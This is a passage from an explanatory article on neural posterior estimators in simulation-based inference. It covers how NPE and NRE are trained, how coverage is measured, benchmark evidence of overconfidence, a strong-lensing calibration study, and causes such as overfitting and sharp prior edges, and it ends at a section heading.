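# Overconfidence and coverage failures of amortized neural posterior estimators

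## What does a neural posterior estimator compute, and what makes it overconfident?

A neural posterior estimator is a neural network that takes in data and returns a probability distribution over the unknown quantities that could have produced those data. Scientists use these networks when they can simulate a process but cannot calculate the probability of a given outcome. Astrophysicists use them to infer the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves, and epidemiologists to estimate how fast a disease spreads.

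The width of the returned distribution matters as much as its centre. Someone given a 95% region for a transmission rate will assume it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. If the network's 95% regions contain the true value only 80% of the time, the estimator is overconfident, and anyone who rules out the values outside them will reject the true value 20% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

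### A simulator without a likelihood

For example, *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (Wieland, Waßmuth et al., 2025) uses several models of an outbreak, including the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. With S susceptible and I infected people in a population of N, new infections occur at rate βSI/N and recoveries at rate γI, so 1/γ is the mean infectious period and β/γ is roughly the number of people one early case infects. In the stochastic version, each step is random, so two runs with the same β and γ give different epidemics. Outbreaks are also only partly observed, and the study's synthetic data are noisy measurements, taken every seven or ten days, of the share of people currently infected and the share infected so far.

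Write θ for the parameters (here β, γ and the initial number of infected people) and x for the data. Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(θ), which expresses what one believes about the parameters before seeing any data. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability of the data if the parameters were θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

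p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

The denominator p(x), the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

The likelihood is where the trouble lies. Between the parameters and the data the simulator passes through a long series of hidden random states z, in this case who was infected and when. To find the probability of the readings one would have to add up every hidden history that could have led to them:

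p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz.

*The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) points out that nobody can compute this integral for a realistic simulator; those used in particle physics have billions of hidden variables. We can still run the simulator, and each run at θ yields one draw from p(x | θ). Methods that work from such draws used to be called likelihood-free inference. The paper argues for the name "simulation-based inference" instead, because most of these methods do estimate a likelihood in some way.

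The best-known older method, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and keeps the parameters whose simulated data fall within some tolerance of the real data. A loose tolerance gives a poor posterior, but a tight one discards nearly every simulation. The procedure also has to start again for each new dataset.

### Two ways to train the network

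Neural posterior estimation (NPE) replaces the tolerance with a fitted function. It has four steps.

1. Draw many parameter values θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once at each value, which gives a set of pairs (θ, x).
3. Choose a flexible family of conditional distributions q(θ | x), computed by a neural network, and adjust the weights so that the average of log q(θ | x) over the pairs is as high as possible.
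4. Feed in the real observation and read off the distribution.

The third step trains the network to place high density on the parameter that generated each simulated dataset. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate this with a ball thrown at an unknown angle in a random tailwind, where only the distance is recorded. They simulate 1,000 throws and train the network on the resulting pairs of angle and distance. Given a distance of 13 metres, the trained network returns a distribution over angles with two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there but an intermediate one cannot.

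In the simplest design, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, which has only one peak. Most users therefore prefer a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that turns draws from a standard normal distribution into draws from q(θ | x). The settings of these transformations depend on x. Because each transformation has an inverse, one can also calculate the density at any θ, which is required to compute the training objective.

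Why should maximising an average log density lead to the posterior? The answer runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(θ) log [p(θ) / q(θ)] dθ.

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose one wants the q that has the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior, on average over all the data that the simulator might produce. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a doctoral thesis, goes through the algebra. Drawing x from p(x) and then θ from p(θ | x) is the same as drawing a pair from the joint distribution p(θ, x), so the target becomes

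E[KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))] = E[log p(θ | x)] − E[log q(θ | x)],

where both expectations on the right run over simulated pairs. The first contains the unknown posterior but none of the network's weights, so training can ignore it. Only the second remains, and making the left side small means making E[log q(θ | x)] large. One can thus fit the posterior without ever evaluating it.

The argument holds for the exact expectation, but a real training run maximises an average over a fixed number of simulated pairs, the simulation budget. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between the population risk, which one would like to minimise, and the empirical risk that training minimises instead. With few simulations, the empirical risk may be a poor guide to the population risk, and they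 attribute the overconfidence of NPE at small budgets to that difference.

Neural ratio estimation (NRE) reaches the posterior through a classification problem. Take the simulated pairs and give them the label 1. Then shuffle them, so that each x sits beside a θ that had nothing to do with it, and give these the label 0. A classifier d(θ, x) trained on equal numbers of both kinds with the usual cross-entropy loss would, at its optimum, output the probability that a pair is genuine:

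d(θ, x) = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ) p(x)].

Dividing d by 1 − d cancels the common denominator and leaves

d / (1 − d) = p(θ, x) / [p(θ) p(x)] = p(x | θ) / p(x),

which is the ratio of likelihood to evidence. By Bayes' rule this ratio times the prior is the posterior. If the classifier outputs 0.8 for some pair, the ratio is 4, and the data have made that θ four times as probable as it was under the prior.

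Classifiers are often easier to train than conditional density networks, but NRE has drawbacks. The product of an imperfect ratio estimate and the prior may not integrate to one. Drawing samples also requires an algorithm such as Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through parameter space and samples each region in proportion to its posterior probability. And an overconfident classifier, with outputs too near 0 and 1, gives a posterior that is too sharply peaked.

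### One network for all observations, or a fresh one for each

Both methods, as described so far, are amortized: the simulation and training are done at the start, and the same network can then be used for any observation. With NPE, computing a new posterior takes milliseconds. This speed helps astronomers who want to point other instruments at a black-hole merger before any signal fades.

Amortization spreads a limited number of simulations over every dataset the prior allows, though a researcher may care about only one. Sequential methods focus their simulations on that single observation. In the first round, they draw parameters from the prior, simulate data and train as before. In each later round, they draw parameters from the previous round's approximate posterior for the real observation, so more and more of the simulations resemble the real data. Because these later parameters no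 longer come from the prior, sequential NPE also needs a correction, such as reweighting the training pairs.

Sequentially trained estimators are hard to check. An amortized network can be tested on thousands of fresh simulations whose true parameters are known, but a sequentially trained one works for only a single observation and has to be retrained for each test case. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested amortized estimators on at least 5,000 unseen pairs of parameters and simulated data. For non-amortized methods, it repeated the entire procedure on only 300 observations, yet this took an average of about 2,800 processor-days per method, against 200 for an amortized one. Repeating the procedure also measures only how it behaves in general, and doesn't test the particular posterior a researcher means to publish. Hermans, Delaunoy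 and colleagues also suspect that if an early round wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds will never simulate there. One compromise is to train on a truncated prior around the real observation, which gives a network that can be tested locally.

### Credible regions and coverage

The true posterior is unavailable for most simulators, so an estimate cannot be compared with it directly. Wieland and colleagues computed a reference posterior for the SIR model by running MCMC on a discretized version. They could not do this for a ten-compartment model of two COVID-19 variants in Ethiopia, where they could only compare two approximate methods with each other. The two methods fitted the data about equally well but disagreed on the shape of the posterior. Delaunoy ran four neural methods on one small problem with the same 10,000 simulations and got four visibly different posterior estimates.

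For simulated data, we always know the parameter that generated each observation, which is enough to test whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. A credible region at level 1 − α is a set of parameter values that holds a share 1 − α of the posterior probability. Many sets meet this definition, and the usual choice is the smallest, the highest-density region, which contains every θ with a density above some threshold. This region can have separate parts. For the ball that landed at 13 metres, it would consist of a band of low angles and a band of high ones. To find the threshold for a 95% region, one can draw samples from q(θ | x), evaluate the density at each, and take the value that 5% of these densities fall below.

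Let R(x) be the region that the estimator gives for data x. Its expected coverage is

C = E[1{θ ∈ R(x)}],

where the expectation runs over pairs from p(θ, x), and the indicator 1{·} equals one if the true parameter lies in the region and zero if not. In practice one simulates n new pairs and counts the share of hits. An exact posterior has C = 1 − α at every level. Hermans and colleagues call an estimator conservative if C is at least 1 − α; below that it is overconfident. These are statements about an average over many datasets, and an estimator can pass on average while failing on a particular one.

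A simple case shows how width turns into coverage. Suppose that the true posterior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the estimate has the right mean but a standard deviation of sσ. Its 95% region runs from μ − 1.96sσ to μ + 1.96sσ. The true parameter lies inside if it is within 1.96s true standard deviations of the mean, which has probability

2Φ(1.96s) − 1,

with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If s is the same for all data, this is also the expected coverage. The KL divergence from the true posterior to the estimate is ln s + 1/(2s²) − 1/2.

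| Estimated width ÷ true width (s) | Coverage of the 95% region | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 92% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 95% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.32 |

A 95% interval that is 70% of the right width misses the true value 17% of the time instead of 5%, and one that is half the right width misses it about a third of the time. Coverage falls further with more parameters. If the estimates for two independent parameters are both 70% of the right width, their joint 95% region covers the true values 77% of the time. With ten such parameters, it covers them about 47% of the time.

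In the last column, halving the width adds more than twice as much KL divergence as doubling it, so the ideal NPE objective, if anything, discourages regions that are too narrow. This is some reason to suspect that overconfidence comes from training on a finite set of simulations rather than from the objective itself.

An estimate can also lose coverage by being in the wrong place. If its width is exactly right but its mean is off by one standard deviation, its 95% region covers the truth only 83% of the time. "Overconfident" therefore describes the loss of coverage without specifying whether the region is too small or misplaced.

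### Which error costs more

Hermans and colleagues argue that a credible region that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. They follow Karl Popper in holding that science advances by refuting hypotheses, since it can never verify them, so they see the purpose of a credible region as excluding parameter values. Wrongly excluding a plausible value may send research in the wrong direction, whereas later data can still rule out an implausible value that the region failed to exclude. They conclude that an estimator should err towards wide regions at any simulation budget, and that it need not match the true posterior closely to be useful.

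The usual measures of accuracy do not distinguish overconfident approximations from conservative ones. In one illustration, Hermans and colleagues compare one of each for the same posterior by training a classifier to tell each approximation's samples from samples of the true posterior. The classifier scores 0.7 on both, where 0.5 means it cannot separate the samples and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The two approximations are equally good by this measure, but only the overconfident one would lead a scientist to reject parameter values that the data still support.

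Delaunoy puts the argument in terms of losses. Let a be the loss from rejecting a true hypothesis and b the loss from keeping a false one. The expected loss is lowest if one keeps the hypothesis whenever its posterior probability times a is at least the probability of the alternative times b. If a is 19 times b, for example, one should keep any hypothesis with a probability of at least 5%. An overconfident posterior that turns a true 10% into 1% would then lead one to reject a hypothesis that should be kept.

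How much more harm a too-narrow posterior does than a too-wide one is an assumption, though, and it depends on the use. A region for β/γ that stretches from 0.8 to 3 leaves a health ministry unable to tell whether an outbreak will die out by itself or spread through most of the population. Laplante and colleagues, who also favour conservative posteriors, warn that methods that only push towards caution can end up uninformative. The case for conservative posteriors is weaker still when the posterior is used directly to choose an action. Deistler and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest average loss over the whole posterior. Too wide a posterior gives extreme values more weight in that average than the data warrant, and may justify an expensive measure against an epidemic that the data make very unlikely.

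Even an estimator that ignores the data and always returns the prior has exactly the right coverage. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage together with a measure such as the expected information gain, which is the average of log q(θ | x) − log p(θ) over simulated pairs (θ, x). This average is zero for an estimator that always returns the prior.

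## How often do trained estimators fail to cover the truth?

The failure rate depends on the simulator, the method, the simulation budget and the credibility level. In the founding study, posted in 2021 and published in 2022, Hermans and colleagues found no common method that was inherently conservative. Some newer estimators have a better record on standard benchmarks, but a cosmology study from August 2026 found serious overconfidence in a network trained on two million images.

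### Seven simulators and seven methods

Hermans and colleagues chose problems that ranged from an artificial test case to simulators that physicists use in research.

| Simulator | Inferred parameters | Data | Time for 1,000 simulations on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP ("simple likelihood, complex posterior") | Two of the five parameters of a normal distribution | Coordinates of four points | 0.2 seconds |
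| Weinberg | Fermi's constant | Scattering angle from a particle collision | 0.2 seconds |
| M/G/1 queue | Three parameters for arrival and service times | Five quantiles of the times between departures | 0.2 seconds |
| Spatial SIR | Infection and recovery rates | One snapshot of an epidemic on a grid | 9 seconds |
| Lotka–Volterra | The predators' reproduction and death rates | Predator and prey numbers over time | 19 seconds |
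| Gravitational waves | Masses of two black holes | Signals from two detectors | 9 minutes |
| Stellar streams | Dark matter mass | Density of stars along a stream | 11 hours |

The comparison covered seven methods. Two were amortized, NRE and NPE with a normalizing flow. Three were sequential neural methods, each with ten rounds of simulation: the sequential versions of NPE and NRE, and sequential neural likelihood (SNL), which learns p(x | θ) and then samples the posterior with MCMC. The last two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation. One kept the 1% of simulations closest to the observed data, or at least 100 of them, and the other refined its choice of parameters over several rounds.

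The simulation budgets ranged from 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 2¹⁷ (131,072). At each budget, the team trained five networks per amortized method and measured their coverage at credibility levels from 5% to 95%. On most problems, they tested each of these networks on 100,000 new simulations but used only 300 for each of the other five methods.

With 300 test observations, a method whose true coverage is 95% can score anywhere from about 92.5% to 97.5% by chance, so the study could not reliably detect a small shortfall in a sequential method's coverage. With 100,000 observations, the chance error is under 0.2 percentage points.

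Repeating the whole procedure for every test observation also made some tests impractical. At the largest simulation budget, the stellar stream simulations would take one processor core about 60 days, and 300 repeats would take 49 years. Hermans and colleagues therefore tested only the amortized methods on the two astronomy problems. SNL ran out of memory on the Lotka–Volterra and spatial SIR problems, where the data have many dimensions.

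### Every method failed somewhere

All seven methods were overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, especially for the sequential methods and approximate Bayesian computation. This is a problem for sequential methods because researchers choose them when they can run only a few simulations.

A large simulation budget did not guarantee good coverage. On most problems, the estimators became more accurate with more simulations, meaning they placed higher density on the true parameters. Sequential NRE on the queueing problem was an exception, and its coverage varied erratically as the budget grew.

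The amortized methods tended to be more conservative than the non-amortized ones. The comparison, if anything, favoured the non-amortized methods, because each could use the full budget on a single observation. Hermans and colleagues recommend amortized methods for sensitive applications, partly because they tend to be more conservative and partly because one can test the same network that will produce the published result. They also found that averaging the posteriors of several networks raises coverage, though not always enough.

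Approximate Bayesian computation, which involves no neural network, was also sometimes overconfident in this study. This happened even though it compared the complete simulated data with the complete observation, so no information was lost in a summary. With any tolerance above zero, the method accepts parameters whose simulated data only resemble the observation, and these can shift the posterior away from the right place. A few hundred accepted parameters are also too few to estimate a credible region reliably.

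These results show that all of these methods can be overconfident, but not how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. The seven problems were selected rather than sampled at random from scientific simulators, and Hermans and colleagues present coverage as curves, without the table of values needed to compute an average shortfall.

### How far the founding study carries over

The problems had at most three unknown parameters. The team found each credible region by evaluating the posterior density on a grid, and the cost of a grid grows exponentially: 100 points per parameter means 10,000 evaluations for two parameters and 10²⁰ for ten. They expected overconfidence to be similar or worse with more parameters, but did not test this. Many applications are well beyond three. For example, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in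 Electricity Markets*, infer 24 costs for 12 power generators from a day's production schedule. (They train their network with balancing, a penalty meant to prevent overconfidence.)

As Hermans and colleagues note, NPE can do without the grid, but some of the other methods in their comparison cannot.

The study also tested the estimators only on data from the simulator that produced their training data, so these failures come from inference alone. Real data could add further errors if the simulator is inaccurate.

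Finally, the networks date from 2021. The normalizing flows were small by current standards, with at most three transformations, and the sequential methods mostly ran with the default settings of a public software package. These results therefore leave open whether better networks have solved the problem. Laplante and colleagues were still trying to repair NPE's overconfidence at small budgets in 2026, but judging the newer families of estimators requires separate evidence.

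### Flow matching and diffusion

Flow matching is a way of training a network to turn noise into posterior samples. A training step takes a random noise vector z₀ and a real example z₁ from the simulations, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and forms the intermediate point

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁.

The network takes z_t and t as input and predicts the direction z₁ − z₀. To draw a sample, one starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Unlike a normalizing flow, the network doesn't have to be invertible, so its designer can use any architecture.

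Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) report the most useful coverage results for this family in *OneFlowSBI*. They trained a single flow-matching network on parameters and data together, with an extra input that marks which quantities are known, so it can sample the posterior, the likelihood or the distribution of any subset of variables. They used at most 30,000 training simulations for each of ten standard benchmark problems and checked calibration on 1,000 new parameter-data pairs per problem.

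The posterior's coverage was close to nominal on eight of the ten problems. It was slightly overconfident on a regression problem with raw binary data, and clearly overconfident on a version of SLCP with many uninformative measurements added. On Lotka–Volterra, a hard problem in which the posterior is only about 5% as wide as the prior, coverage was close to nominal for all four parameters.

This is much better than one would expect from the 2021 results, but Nautival and colleagues check each parameter separately, while Hermans and colleagues used joint regions for all the inferred parameters. An estimator can pass the separate checks and fail the joint one. Suppose two parameters are independent in the true posterior, and an estimator gets the mean and width right for each but reports a correlation of 0.9 between them. Each 95% interval then covers the truth 95% of the time, but the joint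 95% region is a thin ellipse that covers it only about 54% of the time. The good results on eight problems are therefore evidence about individual parameters, and don't show how well the network captures the dependence between them.

Diffusion models, which are closely related to flow matching, learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to the examples. There is a theoretical argument that both methods should avoid overconfidence. According to *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software package for these methods, flow matching tends in practice to spread its samples over all the areas where the true posterior has mass. The paper also cites a formal guarantee for diffusion models trained with a particular weighting, which holds because their training loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

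NPE with a normalizing flow minimises the negative log-likelihood directly, yet Hermans and colleagues found it overconfident on at least one problem. Minimising this loss therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage, so the case for diffusion models has to rest on measured coverage.

### Networks pretrained on synthetic tables

Another recent approach requires no training on the simulator. It uses TabPFN, a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) that its developers pretrained on a wide variety of synthetic data tables. Given a new table and a row with one missing entry, TabPFN returns a distribution for that entry without further training.

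Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, turned this into a posterior estimator. They write the simulated pairs as a table, with the data as features and a parameter as the column to predict. Since TabPFN predicts only one number at a time, they build up the joint posterior parameter by parameter:

q(θ | x) = q(θ₁ | x) q(θ₂ | θ₁, x) q(θ₃ | θ₁, θ₂, x) …

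TabPFN can use only about 10,000 rows effectively, so for larger simulation budgets the method keeps only the simulations closest to the observation. Inference remains amortized because a new observation requires only a new selection of rows.

Vetter and colleagues tested the method on budgets from 100 to 100,000 simulations. With 100, it was substantially more accurate than NPE on most benchmark problems, and they report that its posteriors are well calibrated. That would be an important result if it holds widely, because the older methods did worst on small budgets.

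TabPFN approximates Bayesian inference under the prior that generated its synthetic training tables, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that its uncertainty is closely tied to that prior. A scientific simulator may produce tables unlike any of the training tables, in which case TabPFN's uncertainty estimates could be too narrow or too wide.

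Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, independently tested the method of Vetter and colleagues against two alternatives on 17 problems at 10,000 simulations each. One was their own design, which uses TabPFN only to summarise the data and then trains a normalizing flow on the summaries. The other was ordinary NPE with a learned summary.

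Each method was scored by how well a classifier could tell its samples from those of a reference posterior, with 0.5 as the ideal. The method of Vetter and colleagues had the best score on 11 problems. Taking the best score on each problem, the median was 0.58 across the ten standard benchmarks, which is quite accurate. Across three time-series problems it was 0.86, so even the best posterior was easy to tell from the reference.

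In Pickens and colleagues' own design, the distributions of single parameters were often good while the joint posterior was not. To isolate the problem, they transformed the samples so that the distributions of the individual parameters matched, and on the difficult problems the classifier could still tell the two sets of samples apart. The remaining error was in the dependence between parameters, which a check on one parameter at a time would miss. The classifier's scores do not measure whether the posteriors were too narrow or too wide.

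### Two million lens images

The benchmarks above are small enough to simulate freely. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (Jarugula, Nord and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example from a problem closer to research practice.

When one galaxy lies almost exactly in front of another, its gravity bends the light of the more distant one into arcs. The size of the arcs depends on the distances involved, which depend on how the universe has expanded. The team wanted to use such images to infer Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and w, a parameter that describes dark energy and equals −1 in the standard model. Many combinations of Ω_m and w would produce the same arcs in a single image, so the team needed to combine many lenses at different distances.

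They used NRE because ratios are easy to combine. For independent lenses the likelihoods multiply, so the logarithm of the ratio for a whole population is the sum of those for the individual lenses:

ln r(all lenses | w, Ω_m) = Σ ln r(xᵢ | w, Ω_m).

They trained the classifier on about two million simulated images. To test it, they simulated 100 universes, each with 100 lenses and different values of w and Ω_m, and computed a posterior for each universe with MCMC.

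The uncalibrated posteriors were clearly overconfident. In nine randomly chosen universes, the 68% region missed the true values five times. A perfect estimator would miss about three times on average, but it would miss five or more times in about 13% of such samples, so this is weak evidence. The full set of 100 universes provides stronger evidence. Jarugula and colleagues ranked each universe's true value among its posterior samples. With correct posteriors all ranks are equally likely, but the true values fell too often at the extremes, as happens when posteriors are too narrow. In several cases the estimate of w was at the edge of the allowed range, far from the truth and with a tiny error bar.

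They then applied a correction after training. They replaced the summed log ratio by

ln r̂ = Γ Σ ln r(xᵢ | w, Ω_m) + Δ

and searched for the values of Γ and Δ that made the ranks most uniform on 50 further simulated universes. The search settled on Γ = 0.175 and Δ = 0.119. Δ is the same for all values of w and Ω_m, so it cancels when MCMC compares two of them, and only Γ changes the posterior. A Γ of 0.175 amounts to treating 100 lenses as if they carried the information of 17.5.

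Multiplying a normal distribution's log density by 0.175 makes it about 2.4 times as wide (1/√0.175). If the corrected widths are right, the original posteriors were only about 42% as wide as they needed to be, and a 95% interval for one parameter would have covered the truth about 59% of the time. The real figure may differ somewhat, because the corrected posteriors were a little too wide overall and some of the original ones were also in the wrong place.

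After the correction, the 68% region missed the truth in three of the nine sample universes, and coverage over the full test set was mostly within ten percentage points of the stated level. But the correction has to use a single value of Γ for every combination of w and Ω_m. Jarugula and colleagues also tested nine smaller regions of the parameter space, with mixed results. The table gives results for the full test range and four of these regions. The distances measure how far the ranks are from uniform (zero is ideal).

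| Range of w | Range of Ω_m | Distance for w, before → after | Distance for Ω_m, before → after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.7 to −0.5 (full test range) | 0.22 to 0.77 | 0.69 → 0.41 | 0.83 → 0.33 | Overconfident | Moderately conservative |
| −1.1 to −0.9 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 1.67 → 1.44 | 0.46 → 0.41 | Nearly right for w, somewhat overconfident for Ω_m | Very conservative |
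| −0.7 to −0.5 | 0.22 to 0.38 | 3.19 → 1.44 | 3.19 → 1.35 | Highly overconfident | Nearly right |
| −1.7 to −1.5 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.30 → 0.76 | Slightly overconfident | Moderately conservative |
| −1.7 to −1.5 | 0.62 to 0.77 | 1.71 → 1.70 | 1.44 → 1.70 | Severely overconfident | Still overconfident for w, conservative for Ω_m |

The region in the second row contains the values that most cosmologists accept, with w near −1 and Ω_m near 0.3. The uncalibrated network did fairly well there, and the correction mainly made its posteriors wider than necessary. In the last row, the correction was too weak for w. The correction moved the ranks of at least one parameter further from uniform in five of the nine regions, though the change was negligible in one of these.

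Rescaling also cannot move a posterior that is centred on the wrong value. In the third row, the estimates remained biased, but coverage became nearly right because the wider posteriors now included the true values. Even a perfect network would show some regional errors, because an exact posterior has the right coverage only on average over its whole prior, and each region contains only a small part of that prior.

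The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so a mismatch between simulation and reality can't explain these failures. The simulations were idealised, with no light from the foreground galaxy and with distances known exactly. Jarugula and colleagues tried a balanced version of NRE, but it did not remove the overconfidence.

The researchers trained four networks on roughly 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 million images and found that more data did not detectably reduce overconfidence, though they say ten times as many images might help. Combining lenses may partly explain the overconfidence. If the network makes a small error in the same direction for every lens, the posterior for the population stays off by that amount while narrowing with the square root of the number of lenses. For roughly normal posteriors, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation for one lens becomes a full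 standard deviation for 100 lenses, which makes the result clearly overconfident.

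## Why does training on simulations produce regions that are too narrow?

The NPE training objective should discourage overly narrow posteriors. Each simulated pair contributes a loss of −log q(θ | x), which grows without limit as the estimated density at the true parameter approaches zero. An estimator that leaves out plausible values therefore has a large loss whenever one of them is the true value.

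The exact posterior minimizes the training objective, and an estimator that comes close to this minimum has nearly the right coverage. Laplante and colleagues show that its coverage at any level is off by at most √(D/2), where D is the expected KL divergence from the true posterior to the estimate. If D is 0.02, a 95% region covers the truth at least 85% of the time. The proof first notes that recording only whether θ falls inside the region discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality then uses the remaining divergence to bound the difference in coverage.

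Serious overconfidence therefore means that the trained network is some way from the minimum. The best-understood reason is that training uses a finite number of simulations. Other causes affect only some estimators, and the evidence for them is weaker. (Sharing one network across all observations and using an inaccurate simulator can also do damage, but those are separate problems.)

### Fitting the simulations too closely

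When the data are continuous, no two simulations produce the same x, so a sufficiently flexible network can memorise which θ produced each training x and put a narrow peak there. Halving the width of every peak then lowers the training loss by ln 2 per parameter, however narrow the peaks already are. On new data the peaks are in the wrong places, so narrowing them raises the loss.

Real networks rarely go this far, because their flexibility is limited and users often stop training once the loss on held-out simulations stops improving. But a milder form of the problem affects any fitted model. Laplante and colleagues state the general result that the lowest training loss, averaged over possible training sets, is no higher than the lowest loss the same network could achieve with unlimited simulations. This is because the training loss for any fixed weights equals, on average, their loss with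 unlimited simulations, and choosing the weights after seeing the sample can only lower the training loss.

A linear example shows how much this can reduce coverage. (The numbers are an original calculation, not a published result.) Suppose the data x consist of 20 independent standard normal features, and the exact posterior for a single parameter θ is normal, with a mean that is a weighted sum of the features and a variance of 1. In place of a network, we use maximum likelihood to fit a linear regression with 20 unknown weights and an unknown variance to n simulated pairs (θ, x). This is a simple case of NPE. The model can represent the exact posterior, so any error comes from the finite sample.

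With p features and n training simulations, the fitted variance is on average 1 − p/n times the true variance, because the regression fits its weights partly to the noise. Errors in the weights also raise the expected squared error on new data to (n − 1)/(n − p − 1) times the true variance. If we treat the errors as normal, the 95% region contains the true value with probability 2Φ(1.96s) − 1, where s² is the fitted variance divided by the expected squared error on new data.

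| Simulations (n) | Fitted variance (true value 1) | Squared error on new data | Approximate coverage of the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 88% |
| 200 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 94.5% |

At n = 40, the region is both too small and in the wrong place. Either error alone would reduce coverage to about 83%, and together they reduce it to 67%.

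The training loss does not reveal this. With 40 simulations, the fitted model's average training loss is about 0.37 lower than that of the exact posterior, so the model looks better than the exact posterior. On new simulations, its loss is about 1.41 higher than the exact posterior's.

For linear regression, the textbook prediction interval solves this problem by correcting the variance estimate and adding the uncertainty about the weights. At n = 40 it's typically about 2.2 times as wide as the region above, and it covers the truth exactly 95% of the time. NPE normally outputs the density from a single set of weights, as if those weights were known. Hermans and colleagues suspect that individual neural estimators are overconfident partly because they leave out this uncertainty, but neural networks have no equally simple formula for including it.

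The formula 1 − p/n doesn't carry over to neural networks either. A network may have more weights than there are simulations and still generalise well, so its weight count is a poor guide to how badly it overfits. The evidence that overfitting reduces coverage in practice is experimental. In Laplante and colleagues' Lotka–Volterra example, NPE trained on few simulations produced a posterior concentrated away from the true parameter, while NPE trained on many more produced a wider one that included it. On benchmark problems, their alternative training method both reduced the gap between training loss and population loss and improved coverage. This fits the overfitting explanation, though the method may have improved coverage in other ways too.

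But small simulation budgets don't always lead to overconfidence. In *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (2024), Frazier and colleagues often found intervals that were too wide at small budgets. One plausible reason is that if training stops before the network has learned how θ depends on x, its output will resemble the prior, which is wide and has the right coverage. Whether a small budget produces regions that are too narrow or too wide would then depend on how flexible the network is and how long it trains.

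More simulations aren't a reliable cure either: two million images did not prevent overconfidence in the lensing study by Jarugula and colleagues.

### Sharp prior edges

Scientists often give a parameter a uniform prior between two limits. The exact posterior is then zero outside the limits, and if the data favour values near one limit, the density drops abruptly there from a high value to zero. A standard normalizing flow cannot reproduce this drop because it transforms a normal distribution smoothly. It therefore puts some probability outside the limit and usually gives too little density to the values just inside.

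*Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) compares several types of estimator, including a normalizing flow. On a problem with a known posterior, the flow placed some probability outside the limits of the prior, even though its samples were hard to tell from the exact posterior's. A classifier comparing the two scored 0.543, where 0.5 means a perfect match.

Payerne, Murray and Simon (2026), in *Simulation-based cosmological inference from optically selected galaxy clusters with Capish*, trained NPE on 60,000 simulations to infer six parameters, each with a uniform prior. The estimator was overconfident in coverage tests with all three choices of input data. For the most informative choice, they repeated the test on 1,000 simulations that excluded the outermost 2.5% at each end of every parameter's range, and discarded posterior samples from the same strips. Coverage moved close to the stated level.

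This is a fair test, because restricting an exact posterior to a smaller range gives the exact posterior for the smaller prior. The result suggests that much of the error was near the edges. The strips are also a substantial part of the prior, since removing 5% of the range for each of six parameters removes 26% of its volume. But the test doesn't prove that the smoothness of the flow caused the error, since a network might also do worse near an edge because it has training examples on only one side.

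The effect on coverage can also be in either direction. As a crude illustration, suppose the data contain no information about θ, so the exact posterior is uniform between 0 and 1, and the estimator can return only a normal distribution. The normal with the lowest expected loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.29, and 8% of its mass lies outside this range. Its 68% region covers the true value only about 57% of the time, which is overconfident, but its 95% region includes the whole range, so it always covers the true value. Flows fit much better, but they too may be overconfident at one level and conservative at another.

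Nguyen and Murray (2026), in *Observing the peculiar acceleration of our Solar System with quasar proper motions*, cite the same edge problem and test coverage only on the inner 90% of each parameter's range. Coverage was close to the stated levels for the three components of the acceleration, but clearly wrong for the parameters describing the strength of large-scale noise. They attribute this error to the data containing little information about those parameters.

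Uninformative data can't fully explain the error, because the exact posterior would then be close to the prior, which has the right coverage. More likely, the network had trouble learning a flat posterior with hard edges, even though the test excluded the outermost values. The error probably matters little for the acceleration, since Nguyen and Murray only average over the noise parameters and the acceleration passed its own test.

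Payerne and colleagues recommend training on a wider prior than the analysis needs, or restricting the posterior to a narrower range afterwards. Both keep the relevant values away from the prior's edges. But a wider prior spreads the same number of simulations more thinly.

### Classifiers that become too sure

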